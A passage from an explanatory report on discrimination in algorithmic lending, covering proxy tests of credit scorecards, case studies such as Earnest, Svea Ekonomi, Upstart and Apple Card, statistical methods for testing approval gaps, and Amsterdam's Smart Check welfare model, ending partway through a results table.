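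"FinTech" lenders, which take applications online and decide by algorithm, had racial gaps in rates about as large as other lenders' on loans sold to these two companies. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, their gaps were smaller than other lenders' for mortgages issued in 2009–2015 and for refinancing in 2018–2019.

People often cite an earlier version, the 2019 working paper by Bartlett and colleagues, which was more favourable to algorithms. They reported less price discrimination by algorithms than by face-to-face lenders, and no discrimination by FinTech lenders in approvals. They estimated that, across the market, lenders refused between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applicants because of discrimination in 2009–2015. The overall rate gap was 0.079 percentage points on home purchases (about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan) and 0.036 percentage points on refinancing.

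Neither version compares model classes, because a FinTech lender may use a logistic regression and a bank branch may rely on software to make its decisions. The difference between the two kinds of lender was also fading. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, 45 percent of the largest US mortgage lenders already offered online or app-based applications when the working paper appeared. The results do show that an algorithm can remove the loan officer's prejudices and still charge minority borrowers more, for example if it raises prices for people who are less likely to shop around. An examiner who read only the lender's default model would miss this, because pricing happens afterwards.

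### Scorecards that pass a proxy test

The best evidence on whether ordinary scorecards act as proxies for race comes from the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Federal Reserve staff combined the credit records of 301,536 people with demographic information from the Social Security Administration, so they didn't have to guess race from names and addresses. They used 19 of 312 available characteristics to build three scorecards, one each for people with little credit history, people with serious past problems such as unpaid debts, and people with clean records.

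The staff measured how much the scorecards' inputs served as proxies for race by re-estimating every weight in two ways. First, they used only white borrowers, so that no input's weight could reflect differences between races. Second, they used all borrowers and included race in the regression, then left it out when calculating scores. If the original inputs had been proxies for race, scores would have changed noticeably.

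When the Federal Reserve re-estimated all the weights in a credit-scoring model together, borrowers' scores hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, Black borrowers' average score rose by 0.1 point, and only about 2 percent of all borrowers' scores changed by 5 points or more. This test can detect combinations of inputs that act as proxies for race, which an examiner would miss by checking one input at a time.

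Black borrowers still scored 28.3 points lower than white borrowers on average. More than half of this gap arose because Black borrowers were more often on the scorecards for short or seriously damaged credit histories, where scores are lower. Another 11 points came from differences within the scorecards, mostly in payment history. No characteristic in the model had a correlation with race above 0.1. An examiner could therefore have read each scorecard, checked every input and confirmed that race-neutral weights gave the same scores, without learning how large the gap was.

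The result was different for age, because the average age of a person's accounts partly stood in for the person's own age. People aged 62 or over scored 1.5 points lower than they would have with age-neutral weights, and those under 30 scored 0.4 points higher. Separately, short credit histories made scores too low for recent immigrants, whose records resembled those of young people but who repaid like others of their own age. The length of a credit history is an easy input to understand, but the same length indicates a different risk of default for a 45-year-old immigrant than for a 22-year-old.

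Removing that input from the clean-record scorecard raised recent immigrants' scores by 6.7 points and younger people's by 5.4. Removing inputs about length of credit history from all three scorecards made the scores worse at separating good payers from bad ones, with a standard measure falling from 73.0 to 72.8. That loss of accuracy looks small, though the Federal Reserve stressed that the first input had predictive value beyond its link with age.

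The staff also found that Black borrowers fell seriously behind more often than others with the same score. If the scorecards had exaggerated Black borrowers' risk, one would expect them to fall behind less often than others. The staff couldn't fully explain the difference because the data lacked information about wealth, employment and education. The study used records from 2003 and 2004 and tested no complex models, so it can't show how scorecards compare with modern machine learning.

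### Refused applicants and other gaps in the records

Lenders learn whether someone repays only if they lend to that person. In FinRegLab's test data, 108,015 of 337,737 applicants, or 32 percent, had no repayment outcome, mainly because lenders had refused them. Among the rest, 15 percent defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would be 10 percent if everyone without an outcome had repaid, and 42 percent if they had all defaulted. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the applicants without outcomes.

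It would be unwise to assume that refused applicants resemble approved ones. In the data used by Blattner and colleagues, refused applicants had at some point paid late on 24 percent of their accounts on average, compared with 12 percent for people who had obtained cards. They also had more than three times as many unpaid debts in collection. Even refused and approved applicants with identical files may differ, because the lender may have known something that isn't in the file. Suppose a bank approves people without a credit history only if a branch manager knows that they have steady jobs. Nearly all of them repay, so a model fitted to the records rates people without a credit history as low risk. If the bank then relies on the model alone, it will also approve those without steady jobs.

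The lack of repayment records for refused applicants can also distort comparisons of fairness. A model that underestimates the default risk of the kinds of people lenders used to refuse will approve more of them, and if many belong to a minority, its approval ratio will improve. Its measured accuracy won't suffer, because the available records don't show whether those people would have repaid. Overestimates of their risk are equally hard to detect. Flexible models may be more prone to such errors because they can learn a rule for a small and unusual group, but a scorecard with a separate band for missing information can produce the same errors.

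The two credit card studies also had to infer race from names and addresses, because lenders generally may not record it outside mortgage lending. If 10 percent of the people in each inferred group belonged to the other, and the mistakes were unrelated to credit, a true approval gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 8. Mistakes that depend on where people live could make the gap look smaller or larger, because neighbourhoods also differ in income.

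Repayment records can reflect past discrimination. Blattner and Spiess note the argument that if lenders charged minority borrowers higher interest than others of equal risk, the extra cost would have caused some of their defaults. A model that accurately predicted those defaults would then carry the earlier unfairness forward, even if its formula were easy to read.

Some missing outcomes become available once a new model is in use, because it approves people whom the old one refused. A later paper, *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025), distinguishes the stage that a rule applies to from the stage at which a regulator checks compliance. The regulator can check before the lender trains its model, after training but before use, or after lending begins. The five-input summary belongs to the second of these stages, when the lender can still change the model before it affects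 anyone. The regulator must wait until the last stage to check whether newly approved borrowers repay, and by then those who were wrongly approved may already have defaulted.

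## Lending discrimination cases: what technique was used and how the fault was found

Unlike most loan records, discrimination cases sometimes show how a lender built its model, who could overrule it or how people noticed a fault. In one of the most detailed recent US cases, against the student lender Earnest, the main model in dispute was a scorecard.

### Earnest: a scorecard reported as AI

In July 2025, Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office attributed the alleged harm partly to Earnest's AI models in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Law firms repeated this description. Paul Hastings' *Disparate Impact Lives* describes the disputed input as part of an "AI model", and Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, treats the settlement as a warning about "black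 box" models.

The filed settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes Earnest's first algorithm for refinancing as a "scorecard model". People chose its variables and weights, hypothesizing that these would predict default. The scorecard still counts as AI under the settlement, which defines an AI model as any "algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest uses for automated underwriting decisions. A regulator sorting models by technique would have put it in the tier with the lightest oversight or left it out.

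The scorecard included the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The Attorney General alleged that the rate affected both approvals and loan terms, and that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points for it. Earnest used it until 13 September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

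The input had a plain name and its own subscore, so anyone who read the scorecard could have asked whether it would disadvantage some groups, but nobody was made to check. Under Earnest's own policy, its compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new criterion met the company's fair-lending policy, but never received one. The company also hadn't tested its models for disparate impact.

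Metrey writes that the state objected to the lack of testing, not to the use of public data on colleges. But the filing also alleges that Earnest broke federal credit law each time it used that data. This allegation holds only if the law covers disparate impact, and the CFPB now says it does not.

### Earnest's fixed rule, overrides and refusal notices

Several of the other allegations had little to do with a scoring formula. Until June 2023, Earnest used a single yes-or-no test to automatically refuse applicants who lacked at least a green card, before anyone assessed whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

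Staff could also change the model's recommendations. Written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions, but in practice underwriters overrode decisions and prices until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to weigh them. For example, an underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. In internal messages, staff discussed underwriters' biases and worried about misapplied adjustments.

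The refusal notices were unreliable because employees chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and versions of the menu left out some of the educational variables in the models. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. An applicant refused because of her college could therefore have received a different reason and tried to fix the wrong problem. Earnest knew the variable and its weight, so a complete menu would have prevented this.

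Later, Earnest used a model to generate the reasons for refusals. When it failed to produce a specific reason, the application went to an employee who had no insight into why the scoring model had refused it. The difficulty of understanding a model does seem to have mattered here, though the filing doesn't name the technique. Any type of model can reproduce bias in the decisions it imitates, and the filing also alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, a product launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions.

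Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law, and no court ruled on them. The Attorney General published no approval rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was or how much of it came from the college variable. The filing also doesn't explain what prompted the investigation. Much of the evidence it describes comes from policies, internal messages and the menu.

### What Earnest agreed to test and record

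The settlement covers scoring models, fixed rules and human judgement:

| Part of the process | Testing | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring models | Fair-lending tests every year and after triggers such as a model update or a credible staff complaint | Yearly inventory of each model's training algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and test results |
| Fixed refusal rules | Fair-lending tests every year and after triggers | Each rule's inputs, thresholds, dates of use and test results |
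| Staff judgement | Yearly review of decisions and policies, with controls on overrides | Every decision, for at least four years |
| Refusal notices | A way to check every reason on every notice | Written policies on accurate and specific reasons |

Earnest must also keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the decision, the price and any later record of late payment or default. These records contain most of the facts an outsider would need to check the decisions without understanding the model's formula. The state can request raw data on Massachusetts customers, and Earnest must send an initial compliance report, then annual reports for three years. An internal oversight team must answer staff who raise concerns about bias.

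The settlement doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable or which test Earnest should use, so a lender could meet the schedule with a weak test.

Two terms of the settlement restrict the models. Earnest may no longer use the cohort default rate or a college's rank as inputs, and it must have methods to ensure that it uses "interpretable models" for underwriting. The settlement doesn't define "interpretable", but the old refinancing scorecard would satisfy most definitions, so this requirement would not have removed the college variable. The requirement appears among the safeguards for refusal notices, where it makes sense.

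### Svea Ekonomi: points for sex and language

The fault was even plainer in a Finnish case. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who tried to buy building materials online in July 2015. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated area. He had no payment defaults on record, and the company didn't ask about his income.

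The scoring system gave applicants points based on how common bad credit records were in the groups they belonged to. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. Age and place of residence also affected the score. The man who was refused the loan would have got it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

When he asked for an explanation, Svea first told him it didn't owe him one, then said the decision was based on a statistical scoring service. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to a tribunal. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates the tribunal's decision to 21 March 2018. It also reports a separate order requiring the company to tell the complainant the logic behind its automated decisions.

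The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once. It banned the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable only if the company disobeyed the ban. Svea said it would appeal but didn't, so the decision is final.

According to Sargeant and Magnusson's *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), the tribunal accepted that a lender may assess creditworthiness, but held that this means looking at the person's own credit history, income and assets, not relying solely on statistics about how other people behave. A scorecard based on late payments, income and card use would probably be acceptable, because the tribunal named income, debt and employment among the facts Svea should have considered. A broader reading of the decision would threaten every scorecard, because a scorecard's weights come from other borrowers' records.

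The points made it easy to work out how a woman with the same record would have fared. Someone with access to a boosted-tree model could find this out just as easily by changing the recorded sex and rerunning the model. The applicant lacked access and needed a public official to get it. AlgorithmWatch reports that an outside company supplied the score, while Sargeant and Magnusson describe the scoring system as Svea's own. If AlgorithmWatch is right, Svea itself may not have had the full formula.

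The decision concerned one man's application and didn't establish how many others the system had wrongly refused. The Ombudsman believed other creditors used similar scoring, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reported in *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) that some lenders still hadn't checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

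### Apple Card: an accusation that the data didn't support

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, soon raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The entrepreneur blamed a "black box" algorithm, and customer service couldn't explain the result to him.

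For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services used a regression to analyse nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The bank could also explain its decision for everyone who had complained to the department, citing factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

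The department refers to a "complex underwriting model" but never names the technique. It didn't need to, because it was examining the decisions. The faults it did find were in customer service. Applicants had to wait six months to appeal their credit terms, and people who received a low limit got no explanation, because the law requires reasons only for refusals. The bank dropped the waiting period and later set up a programme with Apple to help refused applicants qualify.

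However, the investigation's regression compares people with equivalent credit records, so it can't show whether using those records puts women at a disadvantage. Suppose women receive average limits of $6,000 and men $8,000, entirely because women have shorter credit histories. Comparing people with equally long histories would show no difference, whereas the effects test would start from the full $2,000 difference. The department doesn't report the overall difference between women and men or the variables in its regression, so readers can't repeat the analysis. It does warn that lawful credit scoring can reflect past discrimination.

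### Upstart: machine learning under a monitor

Upstart, an online lending platform, is the clearest machine-learning example. It too used information about applicants' colleges. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from colleges serving mainly minority students paid more for loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December, it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. The agreement was voluntary and not part of an enforcement action.

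Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by the average admission test scores of incoming students and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It then adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges. Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at the first kind of college and $50,000 at the second. A college of the first kind whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10 percent above its group's average, so Upstart would treat it like a college of the second kind whose graduates earn $55,000.

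People had noticed the education variables without understanding the machine-learning model, just as they could have spotted Earnest's college variable by reading the scorecard. Checking the model's other inputs took statistical tests. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports by the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor didn't find that this was the main reason they were useful.

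The monitor cautions that its method couldn't detect proxies that form when inputs combine inside the model. Yeom and colleagues found that linear regressions can also have this problem, which the monitor associates with nonlinear models.

A comparison of approval rates showed that Black applicants had a significantly lower rate, which under the monitor's method triggered a search for a less discriminatory alternative. Differences in interest rates were too small to trigger one. Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

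### The disagreement over alternatives

The monitor found an alternative model that would probably have been workable and would have reduced the gap. Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future models instead. Upstart adopted all of it except the standard for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the current model scores 0.800 on a measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 0.790 to 0.810, and a fairer model scores 0.796. The fairer model qualifies under the monitor's standard because its score falls within the current model's range. Upstart instead measures the difference between the two models directly. Both are tested on the same applicants, so much of the random variation in the sample cancels out, and the difference might be 0.004, plus or minus only 0.002.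 Upstart would then reject the fairer model because it is measurably less accurate.

Both calculations can be correct. Upstart's is better for showing which model is more accurate, while the monitor wanted to know whether the difference would matter in practice. On one test, the two models predicted default almost equally well. But Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, and the company argued that its investors are very sensitive to accuracy on both. The monitor replied that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, so its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, though no court has ruled on the question.

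Upstart and the monitor also disagreed about when to use the company's newest search technique, which trains a second model to detect disparities and pushes the lending model to reduce them. The monitor wanted Upstart to use it whenever a group's approval rate fell below 90 percent of the comparison group's. Upstart, citing the technique's costs, planned to use it only below 80 percent, unless the model was also overestimating the group's risk. Between 80 and 90 percent, it would otherwise use an older method. If Upstart approved 60 of every 100 white applicants, the two thresholds would be 54 and 48 of every 100 Black applicants.

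Little of this dispute depends on machine learning, because a lender choosing between two logistic regressions would also have to decide how much accuracy to give up and how large a gap should trigger a search.

### Wells Fargo and Navy Federal: lawsuits over unidentified techniques

Two mortgage lawsuits show how hard it can be to connect a gap in approvals to a model. The case against Wells Fargo followed a Bloomberg investigation. According to HousingWire's *Mortgage underwriting algorithm at heart of Wells Fargo's racial disparity lawsuit*, the investigation found that Wells Fargo was the only large bank to refuse more Black applicants than it accepted in 2020, during a refinancing boom.

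The plaintiffs, who sought to represent at least 119,100 people, blamed Wells Fargo's Enhanced Credit Score, which sorts applicants into four risk groups. They alleged that it put Black and Latino applicants in the riskier groups more often, which led underwriters to scrutinise them more closely, according to Claims Journal's *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision*. Their expert called the score a "supervised machine learning model", National Mortgage News reported in *Wells Fargo redlining plaintiffs seek class certification*. That term doesn't identify the model class, since it also covers a logistic regression fitted to past repayments. The inputs the plaintiffs blamed, such as recent credit inquiries and the average age of the credit file, are common on ordinary scorecards.

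In August 2025, the judge refused to let the case proceed as a class action. He found that the plaintiffs hadn't connected the score to the approval gaps or shown a common reason for hundreds of thousands of decisions. Many of the people they wanted to represent had passed an automated system, sometimes the bank's own, before the bank refused them. He did not decide whether the score discriminates.

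Eight Black applicants and one Latino applicant sued Navy Federal Credit Union in December 2023, after CNN reported racial gaps in its mortgage approvals. They allege that the lender's "semi-automated" process, which uses a proprietary algorithm, discriminates, but they don't know which variables the algorithm uses. Navy Federal denies discriminating and says CNN's data left out credit scores, cash deposits and applicants' history with the lender (CU Times, *Most Claims Against Navy Federal’s Racial Mortgage Approval Disparities Are Dismissed*, 2024).

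The trial judge dismissed most of the claims but let the disparate-impact claim continue because the gaps were enough to support it. On 9 February 2026, an appeals court upheld her refusal to allow a class action for damages, because the applicants' circumstances varied too much. By two votes to one, it let the applicants again try to seek a court order on behalf of a whole class. CU Times' *Virginia's Fourth Circuit Judges Split Ruling in Navy Federal's Discrimination Case* (2026) reports that the case would return to the lower court, where the parties would exchange evidence about the algorithm. In April, Navy Federal asked the Supreme Court for more time to file an appeal.

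### What six cases can show about model classes

| Case | Technique | Alleged fault | How it came to light | Outcome | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest | Scorecard with weights set by people; later models unnamed | College default rate, green-card rule, overrides, wrong reasons | State investigation; trigger not disclosed | $2.5 million settlement in 2025 | Any violation; size of the gap |
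| Svea Ekonomi | Points based on group statistics | Use of sex, language, age and residence | A refused applicant's complaint | Discrimination found in 2018; practice banned | How many others it affected |
| Apple Card | "Complex" model, not named | Lower limits for women | Complaints on Twitter | No unlawful discrimination found in 2021 | Overall gap between men and women |
| Upstart | Machine learning | Education inputs; lower approval rate for Black applicants | Advocacy group's report, then a monitor's tests | Most recommendations adopted by 2024 | Any violation; how accurate an alternative must be |
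| Wells Fargo | Described as supervised machine learning | Minority applicants put in riskier groups | News investigation | Class action refused in 2025 | Whether the score caused the gaps |
| Navy Federal | Proprietary algorithm, not named | Lower approval rates for minority applicants | News investigation | Partly revived in 2026 | What the algorithm uses; whether it discriminates |

Only the Finnish case ended in a finding of discrimination, and it involved one of the simplest systems, which shows that simple models can discriminate. Earnest's case is weaker evidence because the company denied the allegations, but it shows that a lender can use a readable scorecard for years without testing it. In the five cases where the trigger is known, people first became suspicious because of the decisions or a known input, not because they had worked through a formula.

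The cases can't show which model class discriminates more often. Suppose 900 lenders use scorecards and 100 use machine learning, and 10 percent of each group have a serious fault. If investigators catch one faulty lender in 30, they will bring about three scorecard cases and probably no machine-learning case, even though both groups have the same fault rate. Faults in simple models may also be easier to document, which would add more scorecard cases. Publicity can instead add machine-learning cases, since "black box" accusations attract journalists.

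Investigators don't choose lenders at random. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) studied US fair-lending actions from 1991 to 2023. Before litigation, the banks that faced it had larger racial gaps in refusals than their competitors. After settling, they refused fewer Black applicants, and other banks in the same cities changed their decisions too. Politics also affects which cases last. *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's redlining deal* (Martinez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal government tried and failed to end a Biden-era settlement with Lakeland Bank over redlining, or avoiding lending in minority neighbourhoods.

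A fair comparison would need data on lenders that nobody has accused. Relman Colfax, Upstart and the two advocacy groups jointly recommended public reporting for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and student loans, similar to what already exists for mortgages. That would let outsiders compare decisions across lenders, but to compare model classes they would also need to know which technique each lender used.

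## Testing decisions directly: what it finds and what it misses

If lenders published their decisions, as Relman Colfax and Upstart recommended, outsiders could test them without seeing the formula behind them. The same tests would work whether a scorecard, a neural network or a loan officer made the decisions. But each test can miss a serious fault or find one that isn't there.

### Comparing approval rates

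Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 450 of 1,000 from group B. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule" used by US employment regulators, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the federal agency that applies the rule calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

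The ratio doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance. To judge that, a tester divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to another:

√(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55/1,000) = 0.022

The gap of 0.15 is about 6.8 standard errors. If the lender treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap of more than two standard errors only about one time in 20, so a gap this large is almost certainly not due to chance.

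Now suppose a small lender has the same approval rates but only 40 applicants from group B, of whom it approves 18. The ratio is still 0.75, but the standard error rises to 0.080, so the gap is only 1.9 standard errors. A tester who requires at least two standard errors would report no significant disparity. These records are compatible with any true gap between about −1 and 31 percentage points. If the true gap is 15 points, a test of this size will miss it slightly more than half the time.

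A very large lender has the opposite problem. With a million applicants in each group, approval rates of 60.0 and 59.8 percent differ by 2.9 standard errors, but hardly anyone would call the difference important. One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on whether the tester counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98 percent of one group and 96 percent of the other, the approval ratio is 0.98, which is close to parity, but the lender refuses the second group twice as often.

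### Comparing errors and calibration

Approval rates take no account of who would repay. Suppose the first lender's 2,000 applicants divide as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 700 | 525 |
| Would repay, and approved | 560 | 420 |
| Would default | 300 | 475 |
| Would default, but approved | 40 | 30 |

The lender wrongly refuses 20 percent of the good borrowers in each group, and 6.7 percent of the people it approves in each group default. On both measures it treats the groups equally, despite the 15-point gap in approvals. But it approves 13.3 percent of group A's defaulters and only 6.3 percent of group B's. Let r be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of its good borrowers whom the lender approves, and d the default rate among those it approves. Then the share of the group's defaulters whom it approves is

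t × r/(1 − r) × d/(1 − d)

Suppose a lender approves the same share of applicants who would repay in two groups, and the same share of those who would default. If the proportion of applicants who would repay differs between the groups, the share of approved borrowers who repay must also differ, unless no approved borrower defaults. A tester who demands equality on every measure will therefore find fault with almost any lender. Testers also can't calculate all these measures for a real lender, because refused applicants have no repayment records.

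A calibration test checks whether predicted risks match what happens. Among people given a 10 percent risk of default, about 10 percent in each group should default. A rate of 7 percent in group B would mean that the model's predictions are too high for that group. The difference between 10 and 7 percent reaches two standard errors with roughly 700 borrowers from each group, all with about the same predicted risk.

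A model can pass this test and still be unfair. Suppose half of group B has a 5 percent risk of default and half has a 25 percent risk, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. If the model ignores the information that separates the two halves, it predicts a 15 percent risk for everyone in group B. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, but the lender refuses the whole group, including the half with a 5 percent risk.

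### Changing one input, and sending test applicants

A tester who can run the model can submit the same application twice with one entry changed. For the woman who scored 569, changing one late payment to none raises the score to 591, just above the cutoff. Changing her sex leaves the score the same, because the scorecard doesn't use it. The test has no sampling error, so one pair of runs would have exposed Svea Ekonomi's points for sex and language.

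Direct testing is much weaker against proxies. A model that reconstructs sex from other inputs will give the same score when the tester changes only the recorded sex. The changed application may also describe an applicant who could not exist, for example someone with a new late payment but an unchanged bureau score. Some faults appear only when two inputs change together, such as the manual scorecard giving more points for a worse record of late payments. A model with 652 inputs, such as FinRegLab's boosted trees, has 212,226 pairs of inputs to test.

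Testing with matched applicants can reveal faults outside the model. Two people with similar finances but of different races approach the same lender, and the tester compares what staff offer them, how much help they get and whether staff encourage them to apply. Suppose staff favour the white applicant in 20 of 100 pairs, favour the Black applicant in 10 and treat both the same in the rest. The difference of 10 is about 1.8 standard errors (the square root of 30 is 5.5), so even 100 pairs would not firmly establish that staff favour white applicants. Because the tester matches the applicants' finances, this method also can't find a disparity that arises when one group's real records contain more late payments or heavier card use.

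### Guessing who belongs to which group

Outside mortgage lending, testers usually have to estimate applicants' race. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose group B makes up 20 percent of the population, an applicant's surname is three times as common in that group as among everyone else, and members of the group are twice as likely as everyone else to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she belongs to group B are (0.2 × 3 × 2) to 0.8, or 1.2 to 0.8, a probability of 60 percent.

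Errors in these guesses can distort the measured gap between groups rather than average out. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approves everyone. The poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B, and the lender refuses everyone. The true approval rates are 70 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B, a gap of 40 points. A tester who assigns everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood will measure a gap of 100 points, because everyone approved is counted as group A and everyone refused as group B.

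Counting each person as a fraction of each group gives the correct gap of 40 points here, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike. Suppose instead that it approves 80 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 30 and 20 percent in the poor one. The true gap is then 30 points, but the fractional method measures 21.6. The method therefore understates the gap when a lender favours members of group A over their neighbours in group B, which is the kind of treatment a tester would want to catch.

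Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, cite a real example from small-business loan applications in which the fractional method with BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points when researchers estimated race from images. Fisher and colleagues, who work for the software company Stratyfy, propose using surnames alone and correcting for how imprecise they are. If a lender approves 66 percent of people whose surnames imply a 90 percent chance of belonging to group A, and 34 percent of people whose surnames imply a 10 percent chance, the two sets differ by 32 points in approvals and by 0.8 in their chance of belonging to group A. The estimated gap is therefore 32/0.8, or 40 points.

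The correction works only if a surname has no connection with approval except through race. Addresses don't meet this condition. In the example where the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood, the same correction would give impossible approval rates of 175 percent for group A and −75 percent for group B. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, Fisher and colleagues cut the typical error in the Black-to-white approval ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

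Without an assumption of this kind, the records may reveal very little. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) finds that it is generally impossible to determine a disparity exactly with only proxy information about group membership. Suppose a tester knows only how many people of each group live in the two neighbourhoods, and that the lender approved 73 of 100 people in the rich one and 27 of 100 in the poor one. Those totals are consistent with any gap in approval rates from 94 percentage points in favour of group A to 14 in favour of group B.

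One way around the problem is to look for unusual treatment without using group labels. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested this approach on a system that the Dutch student-finance agency used to choose students for checks. The system was a simple set of rules, and it contributed to indirect discrimination between 2012 and 2023.

### Choosing what to hold constant

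Testers often compare only applicants who are alike in some respect, such as income. Chen and colleagues give an example in which this choice reverses the result:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 49 of 70 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Low income | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
| Everyone | 55 of 100 (55%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

Group B is 10 points behind overall and 10 points ahead at each income level. Both figures are correct. The lender favours group B among people with the same income, while its reliance on income works against the group as a whole. We can't decide from statistics which figure should count, because that depends on whether the lender is justified in using income.

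Controlling for a disputed input can hide a disparity that the input causes, which was a limitation of the Apple Card investigation. Leaving out a clearly justified input can make ordinary differences in late payments look like discrimination. A lender and its critics can therefore each choose controls that suit them, so they should agree on the list before anyone sees the results.

Even an undisputed gap in approval rates doesn't show what caused it. The 15-point gap between groups A and B could come from the scorecard, staff overrides, or advertising that attracted weaker applicants from one group. Rerunning the model without the overrides would help separate these causes. If group B's approvals rose from 450 to 540 and group A's stayed at 600, the overrides would account for 90 of the 150-approval gap.

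### Testing before anyone is refused

Most outcome tests use decisions that a lender has already made. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that you can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Lenders can partly avoid this problem by running a new model on past applications before it affects anybody, to see whom it would have approved. But new applicants may differ from past ones.

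A lender that knows the test can also tune its model or data to pass. Suppose the true approval ratio is 0.75 and each quarter brings 40 applicants from group B. The measured ratio will reach 0.8 and pass by chance in about a third of quarters. If the lender can choose which of five quarters to report, it has an 85 percent chance of finding one that passes. Gerchick and colleagues use the term "discrimination-hacking" for selecting data or models to get better-looking results. This is harder to do if the tester chooses the period and holds back some applications until the model is final.

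### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam designed a model to be explainable and tested it on real people, though for welfare rather than lending. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank records or visit applicants' homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them.

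According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose an explainable boosting machine. This type of model fits a separate curve for each input and adds the results, much like a scorecard with very narrow bands. The model had 15 inputs, such as assets and past benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes.

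The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
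| Flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

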